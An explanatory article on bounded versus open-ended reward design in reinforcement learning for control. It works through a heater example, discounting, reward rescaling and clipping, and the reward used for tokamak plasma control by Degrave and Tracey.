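# Bounded and Open-Ended Reward Specification in Reinforcement Learning for Control Tasks

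## How a control task becomes a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a number that scores its behaviour. Engineers use it for control problems, in which a machine must bring something into a desired state or keep it there. Examples include controlling the plasma in a fusion device, the legs of a walking robot and the temperature of a building. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts it to raise the score. A designer has to decide what the score measures, and can make it stop rising once the machine does the job well enough or keep rising with more speed, points or power.

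### A heater as a learning problem

A heater that must hold a room at 20 degrees Celsius illustrates nearly all the vocabulary. The *agent* is the program that learns. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, here the room, the heater and the weather outside. The *state* describes the environment at one moment, and for the heater, the indoor and outdoor temperatures are enough. At each time step, say every fifteen minutes, the agent takes an *action* by setting the heater between 0 (off) and 1 (full power).

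The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. An old-fashioned wall thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off above. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the numbers inside it. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on steering fusion plasmas, distinguishes the state from *observations*, which are whatever the sensors report. This matters in real machines because the policy works from observations, and a thermometer on one wall does not give the full state of a room.

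Some invented physics will make the example definite. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, the room loses 2 per cent of the indoor-outdoor difference at each step, and full power adds one degree per step. With $T_t$ for the room temperature at step $t$ and $u_t$ for the heater setting,

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 0.02\,(5 - T_t) + u_t .$$

At 20 degrees the room loses 0.3 degrees per step, so a heater setting of 0.3 holds it there. If the heater stays on full, the room settles at 55 degrees.

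After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number, and training tries to maximize the total. An obvious choice here is minus the squared error, $r_t = -(T_t - 20)^2$, which gives 0 at 20 degrees, −1 at 19 or 21, and −9 at 17. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which also starts with a thermostat, instead gives +1 whenever the temperature is within 2 degrees of the target, so 18.5 degrees earns the same reward as 20.

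The reward for a single step is a poor guide to action, because heating a cold room raises the reward only later. Training therefore aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an *episode*, which is one run of the task from a starting state to an end. For the heater, an episode might be a day. In *Towards Optimal District Heating Temperature Control in China with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each episode simulated an entire heating season, with the weather drawn at random from records for seven cities, and the reward penalised departures from a target room temperature.

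Designers often give later rewards less weight by choosing a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiplying the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away (about a day, for the heater) counts for 37 per cent of its original value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100 instead of growing without limit. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, a survey for control engineers, Recht (2018) introduces discounting largely as a mathematical convenience and complains that it adds another setting to tune.

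Put together, the objective is to find the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $N$ is the last step of the episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything unpredictable, such as the weather or someone leaving a window open.

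The designer has to express everything they want from the machine in $r$. The method assumes that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This assumption is known as the *reward hypothesis* and is credited to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives five axioms that a set of preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, including that the preferences compare every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles. The hypothesis therefore does not cover someone who thinks that two aims cannot be weighed against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should keep this restriction in mind. Holding a room at 20 degrees does not raise this difficulty, but the hypothesis still leaves the designer free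 to choose a reward that stops rising at some level of performance or one that never does.

### The same task as a cost

Control engineers usually minimize a total *cost* instead of maximizing a return. Here the cost is $c_t = (T_t - 20)^2$. Since $r_t = -c_t$, the policy with the largest return is also the policy with the smallest total cost. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) state this correspondence in one line of algebra in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. Control and reinforcement learning also use different terms for the same concepts, so Bertsekas (2018) included a dictionary in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and only a few of its entries are needed here.

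| Reinforcement learning | Control engineering | For the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Controller | The program that sets the power |
| Environment | Plant | Room, heater and weather |
| Action | Control | A setting from 0 to 1 |
| Policy | Feedback law | The rule from temperatures to a setting |
| Reward | Minus the cost of one step | $-(T_t - 20)^2$ |
| Return | Minus the total cost | The sum over a day |

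A squared error is never below zero, so the designer knows the best possible score for a step before training starts, and an observer can tell when the room has reached it. From a cold start at 17 degrees, the best the heater can do is run on full for four steps, which takes the room through 17.76, 18.50 and 19.23 to 19.95, then drop to a setting of about 0.35 to reach 20, then hold at 0.3. Without discounting, the squared errors along the way are 9, 5.02, 2.24, 0.59 and nearly zero, for a total of 16.84. The total would be higher with a weaker heater and lower with a stronger one. Once the room is at 20, though, each further step adds zero, and neither more power nor a better policy can improve on that.

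The floor has a second use, which partly explains why control engineers like it. In the example, the cost still to come, or cost-to-go, falls from 16.84 to 7.84, then 2.82, then 0.59, then practically nothing, and each drop equals the cost just incurred. The cost-to-go can never rise, and it is zero only at the target. Engineers call a quantity with these properties a Lyapunov function and use one to prove that a system will settle where they want it. Vernade and colleagues show that the lowest achievable cost-to-go is such a function in the standard textbook case, where the system is linear and the cost adds up squared errors and squared control effort, so the optimal controller also stabilizes the system.

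Now suppose the designer wants the room to be as warm as possible and writes $r_t = T_t$. A room at 20 degrees earns 20 per step, a room at 21 earns 21, and the reward keeps rising with temperature, with no point at which the task is complete. The best policy is to run the heater at full power at every step. The temperature climbs towards 55 and stops there only because the walls leak heat and the heater has a maximum power. With a heater twice as powerful, the same reward would lead to a room at 105 degrees.

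Changing the sign does not make an unbounded function bounded. The cost $c_t = -T_t$ has no lower bound, just as the reward $T_t$ has no upper bound. The two heaters differ in the shape of the function, and either field could write either shape, but their habits differ. According to Vernade and colleagues, control engineers most often aim at a state of zero cost, which is the target. Vernade and colleagues contrast this with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that serves as a standard test for learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning researchers typically train it to run as fast as it can, with no reference motion to follow, whereas a control engineer would be inclined to prescribe a trajectory for its six joints and keep each one close to it.

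*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls minimizing cost and maximizing reward "almost" equivalent. It proves that both give the same best policy for all the usual ways of adding up costs, but cautions that people who think in terms of reward tend to invent bonuses that "motivate" a robot to behave in some preconceived way, when a concrete quantity such as profit would serve them better. Two reward functions with the same best policy can also differ in how long an algorithm takes to find it. Recht points out that subtracting a million from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 makes a basic random-search method take about a million times as long, even though the ranking of policies stays the same.

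Real designs seldom stay as clean as the squared error. As Recht puts it, the physics of a system comes to the engineer more or less as given, while the cost function is entirely the engineer's own choice, and refining it until the controller meets its specifications is something of an art. Energy is the usual complication in heating. *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained room-temperature controllers on

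$$r = -\max\{L - T,\; T - U,\; 0\} - \alpha E ,$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits of comfort, $E$ is the energy used in the step and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term is zero anywhere inside the comfort band. The second is zero only when the heating is off. The reward therefore has a ceiling of zero that a controller cannot hold through a cold spell, and what it does instead depends on the trade between the terms. Put the band at 18 to 22 degrees in the invented room above. Holding 20 takes a setting of 0.30 and holding 18 takes 0.26, so with a small $\alpha$ the best policy parks the room at 18, the bottom edge. A designer who really wanted 20 has written down something else. With a large enough $\alpha$ the best policy lets the room go cold.

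### What the reward does in training

Training starts from a network whose settings are more or less random. The algorithm repeatedly runs the network through an episode, computes the reward at each step, and changes the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. When the results are good enough, the designer freezes the network and installs it.

After training, the reward is normally no longer used. Tracey and colleagues write that the reward for their plasma controllers drives how behaviour develops in training but "is not computed during deployment". A trained heater controller maps thermometer readings to power settings. If the target temperature was always 20 in training, the number 20 need not appear anywhere in the controller.

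Because the reward is normally used only in training, it can depend on quantities that no sensor in the house measures, such as the temperature at the centre of the room. The simulator can calculate them, and the installed controller doesn't need them. However, the installed controller then has no reward signal to show that it is performing badly. In a draughtier house than any it met in training, it will respond to low readings only in the ways it has already learned. By contrast, the adaptive controllers that Vernade and colleagues describe measure the tracking error (the gap between the actual value and the target) while the machine runs, and keep adjusting themselves to reduce it. Some reinforcement learning systems also continue training while in use.

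In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues more broadly that reward is better understood as something that shapes the network during training, that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", than as something the trained agent values or seeks. The argument is conceptual, and it hardly matters for a heater, since nobody supposes that a small network controlling a radiator wants anything. But it does imply that a ceiling on the reward during training doesn't by itself establish a matching limit on what the finished controller does. People have to examine trained controllers to find out whether there is one.

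The two heaters differ only in their reward formula. The reward $-(T_t - 20)^2$ sets a target temperature of 20, whereas $T_t$ always rewards more warmth, so only the walls and the size of the heater limit the temperature. Designers of rewards for fusion devices, robots and games face the same choice, with higher stakes and much messier formulas. The question in each case is what changes when the designer sets a target.

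## What it means for an objective to be bounded

The heater with the reward $-(T_t-20)^2$ has a bounded objective in the sense that no step can earn more than zero. Researchers also use "bounded" for several other properties. It is easy to show that an objective has one of these properties and then argue as though it had another, so five meanings need to be distinguished.

- *Limited reward per step.* No single step can earn more than a fixed number. A thermostat reward of 1 inside a comfort band and 0 outside it has this property.
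- *Limited return.* The total over an episode, discounted or not, cannot exceed a fixed number. A game that pays 1 for a win and nothing for anything else has this property.
- *A maximum the agent can reach.* Some achievable level of performance earns the most that the formula allows. For the squared-error heater that level is 20 degrees.
- *A task that ends.* An event in the task, or a clock, stops the episode.
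- *Limited means.* The agent has a fixed supply of whatever it acts with, such as power, time, money or memory.

Limited means restrict what the agent can do. The other properties concern the score and the timetable, and a task can have all of them while leaving the means open. For example, suppose the squared-error heater task starts with the room at 17 degrees and ends after a day. Neither the reward for a step nor the return can exceed 0, and a room at 20 degrees earns exactly 0. The original heater's best run, with four steps at full power, had a total squared error of 16.84. If the heater is replaced with one 3.24 times as powerful, the best policy still uses full power, and the room reaches 20 degrees in a single step, because 17 − 0.24 + 3.24 = 20. The total error drops to 9. The reward formula has not changed, and the best policy uses all the extra power to reach the target sooner.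 An even stronger heater would earn nothing more from this starting point, but the figure of 3.24 follows from the cold start and the leaky walls, not from any limit the designer chose.

A bounded agent can also have an open-ended objective. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite number of internal states, counting everything the program stores, including its memory and learned numbers. Every program on a real computer meets this definition, and the paper gives the game-playing systems DQN and MuZero as examples. The definition places no limit on the agent's objective. For example, a controller that always outputs full power needs only one internal state, and it is the best policy for the heater whose reward is $T_t$.

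### From a limit on each reward to a limit on the return

Capping the reward at each step does not guarantee a finite return (the total reward), as Majeed (2021) warns in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of 1 per step, continued forever, adds up to infinity. Infinite returns are useless for comparing policies. If one heater holds the right temperature on every step and another on every second step, both collect an infinite total.

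Discounting is the usual repair. Suppose that every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and that the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1. The return $G$ then satisfies

$$|G| = \left|\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t |r_t| \;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \;=\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first inequality holds because rewards of opposite sign can only cancel, and the second replaces the magnitude of every reward with the largest one possible. The final equality follows from multiplying the sum $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ by $\gamma$, which gives the same series without its first term, so $\gamma S = S - 1$ and $S = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Since the bound holds for every run, it also holds for the average over runs. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) states this bound as a lemma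 that covers every fixed policy.

If rewards are at most 1, the return cannot exceed 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, or 1,000 with $\gamma = 0.999$. Information about a particular run can lower this ceiling. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that receives a reward of 10 on each step when no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and loses 1 for most actions. The discount factor is 0.9, so the general formula gives a ceiling of 100. In the paper's example, the robot spends the first few steps fetching and delivering mail, which adds only 12.2 to the return. The rest of the run can add at most about 53, so the return stays below 66.

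The upper bound on the return depends partly on the choice of units. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) multiplies the return by $1-\gamma$, which puts it back between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range and does not change the ranking of policies. The discount factor still matters, because it determines how much weight later rewards receive. At $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after the first 459 steps can change the normalised return by at most 0.01. For a heater that acts every fifteen minutes, 459 steps take a little under five days.

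An objective can be finite without discounting. One option is the long-run average reward per step, which can never exceed the largest single reward. Majeed points out a drawback of this average, which is that it does not account for delay. A heater that leaves the room cold for a year and then holds 20 degrees forever has the same long-run average as one that warms the room on the first morning. The structure of the task can also bound the return. Boutilier and colleagues describe problems in which the agent receives a reward only on reaching a goal and nothing afterwards. The return then has an upper limit even if the number of steps is not known in advance.

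### Why theorists assume bounded rewards

A reader who opens a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning will usually find bounded rewards among its assumptions. The assumption is there to make proofs work, and the standard theorem about Q-learning shows how. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards

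$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives conditions under which the table converges to the correct values. The problem must be finite and discounted, the algorithm must keep returning to every state and action, the size of its corrections must shrink at a suitable rate, and the rewards must stay within a fixed bound.

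The proof relies on a property called contraction. Applying the same exact update to two different tables of values shrinks the largest disagreement between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, because the same reward enters both tables and cancels in the difference. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a disagreement of 100 falls below 1 after 459 updates. The size of the rewards does not affect this. Bounding the rewards is still useful because it keeps the correct values finite, so that there is something to converge to, and limits how far one extreme sample can distort an estimate.

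Theorists also want to know how quickly an algorithm learns. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this mainly by sample complexity, the number of samples needed to guarantee, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. They also discuss regret, which is how much less reward the algorithm collects while learning than an optimal policy would have collected. The error threshold and the regret are both in units of reward, so a guarantee of coming within 0.1 of the best means little without a fixed reward scale. For one version of Q-learning, *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) fixes the rewards between 0 and 1 and derives a sample requirement that grows, other things being equal, as $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$. Moving $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 100,000. The survey adds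 that methods tailored more closely to the problem need fewer samples.

According to the same survey, assuming bounded rewards loses no generality in a problem with finitely many states and actions. This is because a finite list of numbers has a largest member. The assumption is therefore almost no evidence of restraint. In the invented room, temperatures run from 5 to 55 degrees, so the squared-error reward lies between −1,225 and 0, and the reward $T_t$ lies between 5 and 55. Both are bounded, as the theorem requires. The second can be rescaled to $(T_t-5)/50$, which lies between 0 and 1, but its best policy is still to run the heater at full power forever.

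Some theorists do not assume that rewards are bounded. In *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhuang (2021) considers rewards whose extreme values occur too often for ordinary averages to be reliable, as happens in many real systems. Zhuang replaces those averages with estimates that tolerate outliers and obtains algorithms with near-optimal regret.

Researchers who bound the reward disagree about whether to limit each step or only the total. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) reports that most earlier work in effect limited each step. If an episode has 100 steps and a total reward of at most 1, no step can give more than 0.01. Li and colleagues limit only the total, which they consider more natural when rewards are rare. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon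 Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) notes that a single step may then give a large part of the total reward. For example, a game that gives no reward until a win on the last move fits the weaker assumption but violates the older one. Li and colleagues prove that, under the weaker assumption, the number of episodes needed for learning need not grow with episode length, provided the numbers of states and actions stay fixed. They wanted to compare long and short tasks fairly, and neither assumption was meant to moderate an agent's behaviour.

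### Rescaling and clipping

Dividing rewards by a positive constant and clipping them can both bring large rewards into a small range, but clipping can change which course of action is best. Suppose one course of action earns a single reward of 10 and another earns three rewards of 1. Without discounting, the totals are 10 and 3. Either method can bring these rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing every reward by 10 makes the totals 1 and 0.3, so the first course of action is still better. Clipping the original rewards, which replaces anything above 1 with 1, makes the totals 1 and 3, so the second is now better.

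*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses the fact that the only transformations of value that preserve the ranking of gambles are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. A cap on returns can change this ranking. An even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 5 on average, so it beats a certain return of 1, but if returns are capped at 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 and loses. Any cap that takes effect will change some choice of this kind.

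Clipping is still useful because it keeps the corrections made during training to a similar size across tasks, and many agents for Atari video games have relied on it. But *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that if every non-zero reward is larger than 1, an agent trained with clipping learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size.

Adding a constant to every reward needs more care than multiplying. Majeed gives the standard formula for moving rewards from any range into the range 0 to 1,

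$$\tilde r = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}},$$

and states that it leaves the decision problem unchanged. That is right when the interaction goes on for ever, because every policy gains or loses the same amount. It can fail when the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. Imagine a maze in which each step costs 1 until the agent finds the exit. The best policy takes the shortest route. Add 1 to each step's reward, and every route earns zero, so all policies tie. *Reward Centering* (2024) gives an example of this kind to explain why its own method, which subtracts the average reward, suits continuing tasks and not episodic ones. Add 2 instead, and each step in the maze earns 1. Now the best policy is never to leave.

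### Capped steps and unlimited time

The altered maze illustrates that capping the reward per step does not cap the number of steps. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step and already does so on every step, it can increase its total only by taking more steps. Without discounting, a run of $n$ such steps earns $n$, and a run of $n+1$ earns $n+1$.

Discounting makes the gain from lasting longer small without removing it. The return from $n$ steps at a reward of 1 is

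$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return is 63.4 after 100 steps, 99.3 after 500 and 99.996 after 1,000. Each further step increases the return, but no finite run reaches 100. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026), a paper on forecasting machine breakdowns, proves that the discounted time to failure never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, even on runs without a failure.

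At 20 degrees, the squared-error heater earns 0 per step, so an extra hour on target adds nothing to its total reward. The comfort-band thermostat earns 1 per step at the same temperature, so an extra hour adds 4. Both rewards reach their upper limit at 20 degrees, but if the agent can prolong the episode, only the second gives it a reason to. This is one complication in asking whether a bounded reward restrains an agent.

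A designer who wants the total to stop counting has to cap the total. Say a robot picks apples and ten are enough. Paying 1 per apple, with any cap on the reward for a single step, does not express this, because the eleventh apple earns as much as the first. Let $h_t$ be the number already picked, $r_t$ the number picked in this step, and $C = 10$. The reward should then be

$$r'_t = \min(h_t + r_t,\, C) - \min(h_t,\, C),$$

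which pays for the tenth apple and not for the eleventh. These payments add up to the smaller of $C$ and the total picked. The robot also needs to observe $h_t$, since otherwise nothing tells it whether the next apple is worth picking.

The formula is a special case of a method that Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) present in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their method covers objectives other than the sum of the rewards, such as the largest or smallest reward. At each step the agent receives the change in the objective since the previous step, and its state includes whatever information about past rewards is needed to compute that change. They prove that an ordinary learning algorithm then maximises the intended objective. In one test they trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and penalised it for its highest speed during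 the descent. It achieved a consistently better trade-off between speed and landing reward than an agent penalised for squared speed at every step.

### A ceiling approached and a ceiling reached

The discounted survival reward approaches 100 but never reaches it in finite time. A single-step reward can also approach a limit without reaching it. Let $x$ be a measure of performance, such as distance covered. We can compare two ways of converting $x$ to a reward between 0 and 1.

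| $x$ | $1-e^{-x}$ | $\min(x,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1 |

The function $\min(x,1)$ *saturates*, meaning that it reaches its maximum at $x = 1$ and further distance adds no reward. The function $1-e^{-x}$ is also bounded, but its slope, $e^{-x}$, is positive everywhere, so more distance always adds some reward. If the reward depends on one final value of $x$ and there is no uncertainty, maximising $1-e^{-x}$ selects the same policy as maximising $x$, which is unbounded.

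The choice of reward matters when outcomes are uncertain or when energy use is penalized. Under $1-e^{-x}$, a certain $x$ of 2 scores 0.86, while an even chance of 0 or 10 scores just under 0.5 on average, although the gamble has the higher average distance. Suppose the designer also subtracts 0.01 for the energy used per unit of distance. Under the plain reward $x$, each unit adds a net 0.99, so going further always increases the total. Under $1-e^{-x}$, the total rises only until the slope falls to 0.01, at $x = \ln 100$, or about 4.6. Under $\min(x,1)$, the total is highest at $x = 1$. The stopping point under $1-e^{-x}$ depends on the size of the energy penalty, and without a penalty the total would keep rising with distance.

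Mathematically, $1-e^{-x}$ keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it, but in the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, it rounds to exactly 1 once $x$ passes about 17. Random variation in training will usually hide the remaining gains well before that. A designer who wants the reward to stop rising at a known level would do better to write that level into the formula than to rely on rounding.

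An agent with a saturating reward can still have reason to aim above the threshold. If $x$ varies between runs, aiming somewhat higher than 1 increases the expected reward, because $x$ can then still reach 1 on a bad run.

### Open-ended objectives

An *open-ended objective* is one whose formula, for any level of performance, however high, gives a better score to some higher level.

An objective is open-ended if its formula does not reach a maximum at any definite level of performance, regardless of what the machine can achieve. The reward $T_t$ is open-ended even though the hypothetical room cannot get hotter than 55 degrees. An objective can also be both bounded and open-ended. The reward $1-e^{-x}$ never exceeds 1, but it keeps increasing with $x$.

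A cap on the reward affects the agent's best policy only if the agent can reach it in practice. Capping the heater's reward at $\min(T_t, 200)$ gives it a maximum, but the room would need a heater 3.9 times as powerful to get there. With the current heater, the best policy is the same as with no cap.

An open-ended objective is also different from *open-endedness*, the name of a research programme on systems that keep producing new things, often including new tasks for themselves. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended, relative to an observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if later products become harder and harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable if seeing more of the past makes them easier to predict. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*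 (2025) uses the same definition in discussing the risks of such systems. The heater rewarded for $T_t$ has an open-ended objective but is not an open-ended system, because it warms the room to 55 degrees and stays there, and after a day an observer has nothing left to learn. Conversely, a program could invent a new puzzle every morning and score each attempt as a pass or a fail. Its output might stay novel for years, even though each puzzle had an objective that the solver could fully meet.

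Whether a task is bounded or open-ended is often unclear until someone writes down the reward. If the reward for "Survive as long as possible" is 1 per step, the reward at each step is bounded, and discounting bounds the return as well. The objective is still open-ended, because a longer life always scores higher. Ending the episode at 500 steps would change that, since an agent that lasted 500 steps would receive the maximum return. "Win at Go" has a maximum that one victory reaches. Averaged over many games, though, the reward is the probability of winning, and an agent that wins 99 per cent of the time can still improve until it wins every game. Whether "Maximise score" is bounded depends on whether the game's rules allow a highest possible score. The strength of the motors limits "Run as fast as possible" in practice, but the reward formula does not include that limit.

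The table below uses the simplest reward for each description. It has no column for limited means, because none of these rewards limits or penalizes the use of power, memory or computing.

| Objective and reward | Most that one step can earn | Most that an episode can earn | Where nothing more can be gained | What ends the episode | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the room at 20 degrees: $-(T-20)^2$ | 0 | 0 | At 20 degrees | The clock, after a day | No |
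| Survive as long as possible: 1 per step | 1 | 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$; no limit without discounting | Nowhere, short of never failing | Failure | Yes, in time survived |
| Win at Go: 1 for a win, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | At a win; over many games, at winning all of them | The end of the game | No |
| Maximise score: points as the game awards them | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules and on how long play can last | At the top score, if the game has one | The end of the game | Yes, unless the game has a top score |
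| Run as fast as possible: forward speed | No limit in the formula; the body sets one | No limit in the formula | Nowhere | Usually the clock | Yes, in speed |

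## Controlling fusion plasma with a reward between 0 and 1

Most uses of reinforcement learning in fusion research belong in the first row of that table, holding a quantity at a target. The machine being controlled is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a plasma, a gas of charged particles hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The coils' magnetic fields push on the plasma's own electric current, so the coil voltages determine the plasma's position and shape. Physicists like a tall cross-section because it keeps heat in better, but a tall plasma is unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows exponentially until the plasma hits the wall. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 consecutive discharges (single runs of the machine) ended in a disruption,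 a sudden loss of the plasma. Runaway vertical motion caused 77 per cent of those disruptions. The controller has to correct the coil voltages thousands of times a second, using magnetic sensors that do not measure the plasma's shape directly.

Engineers usually control the plasma in a tokamak with several separate feedback loops, which they have to redesign when the target shape changes. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these loops with one neural network. They trained it in a simulator and then ran it without further adjustment on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, where it read 92 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

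### From tracking errors to one number

The designer starts with a list of targets, such as the plasma current and 32 points that the boundary should pass through. These targets can change during a run. Computing the reward for a step then takes five operations.

1. Take the difference between each target and the value in the simulator.
2. Convert each difference to a score between 0 and 1 with a curve that gives 1 for little or no error and nearly 0 for a large one.
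3. Combine the scores into a single number between 0 and 1, using a formula that favours the worst of them. A similar formula merges the 32 boundary errors into one.
4. Rescale the result so that one second of perfect control adds up to 100. At 10,000 steps a second, one step can earn at most 0.01.
5. If the plasma or the coils reach a forbidden state, stop the episode and give a large negative reward.

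For the third operation, Degrave and colleagues used either a geometric mean or a formula that Tracey and colleagues write out as

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i e^{\alpha x_i}},$$

where $x_i$ is the score for one objective and $w_i$ its weight. With $\alpha$ near zero this is an ordinary weighted average. With $\alpha$ well below zero, the exponential gives low scores most of the weight, and the result comes close to the lowest score. (The formula's usual name is "smooth maximum", although with a negative $\alpha$ it works as a smooth minimum.)

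With $\alpha = -5$, the formula gives 0.33 for two equally weighted objectives that score 0.9 and 0.3, well below their average of 0.6. Raising the worse score from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the result to 0.44, but raising the better one from 0.9 to 1 lowers it slightly, to 0.32. Increasing a score lowers the result whenever that score exceeds the combined value by more than $1/|\alpha|$, which here is 0.2. A controller with one bad error therefore gains nothing by perfecting the rest. The geometric mean penalizes the low score less, giving 0.52 for the same pair, and it rises when either score does.

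Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the discounted return cannot exceed 1. Rewards more than 459 steps ahead have almost no weight, and at 10,000 steps a second, 459 steps take 46 milliseconds.

On the real machine, Degrave and colleagues measured these root-mean-square errors:

| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Boundary error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence: ramp the current, stretch the plasma, move it, shut down | 0.62 | 0.75 |
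| Very tall plasma (height 1.9 times width) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction, with beam heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The researchers considered errors of up to 5 kA and 2 cm a reasonable aim for the basic sequence, and every row meets it. The boundary errors come from a reconstruction that typically agrees with camera images to about 1 cm, so differences between the smallest errors mean little. The snowflake's further target is a pair of X-points, places where the magnetic field lines cross in the shape of an X. The controller brought them from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm, but their positions were off by 3.7 cm, which is large compared with the final gap. In another experiment, the controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds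 of the test.

This kind of reward leaves the controller free to choose anything not on its list of targets. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only the plasma's position and current, training produced a controller that gave the plasma a squat shape, which removes the vertical instability. This satisfied the task as written, but an experimenter who needed a tall plasma would have had to add height to the list. The termination penalty also has limits. The controllers learned to avoid forbidden states in simulation, but Degrave and colleagues say this does not guarantee that the controllers will avoid disruptions, and recommend a separate protection system for any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions.

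### How exacting to make the curve

The second operation, the curve from error to score, is where the designer decides how good is good enough. Tracey and colleagues define it with two reference errors. At the *good* error or anything smaller, the score is 1. At the *bad* error it is 0.1, and beyond that it falls quickly towards 0. For an error $e$ larger than the good one,

$$f(e) = \frac{2}{1+19^{x}}, \qquad x = \frac{e - e_{\text{good}}}{e_{\text{bad}} - e_{\text{good}}}.$$

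The 19 is there to make the score exactly 2/20 at the bad error. (The scaling formula printed in their paper has the two reference errors the wrong way round, but their text and footnotes define them as here.)

The original setting for the plasma's boundary treated an error of 0.5 cm as good and 5 cm as bad. Tracey and colleagues tried a tighter setting, with good at 0 and bad at 2.5 cm. An error of 1 cm gives $x = 0.5/4.5 = 0.11$ and a score of 0.84 under the original setting, compared with $x = 0.4$ and a score of 0.47 under the tighter one.

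| Error (cm) | Score with good 0.5, bad 5 | Score with good 0, bad 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

Both curves are bounded and give a controller with zero error the maximum reward of 1, but they slope in different places. The original curve reaches its maximum at 0.5 cm, so reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.2 cm adds nothing, whereas it adds 0.17 under the tighter curve. Far from the target, the original curve rewards improvement more. Reducing the error from 10 to 5 cm adds nearly 0.1 under the original curve and about 0.005 under the tighter one. A learning algorithm that starts with a bad controller and uses the tighter curve has to detect that small difference despite random variation in the results.

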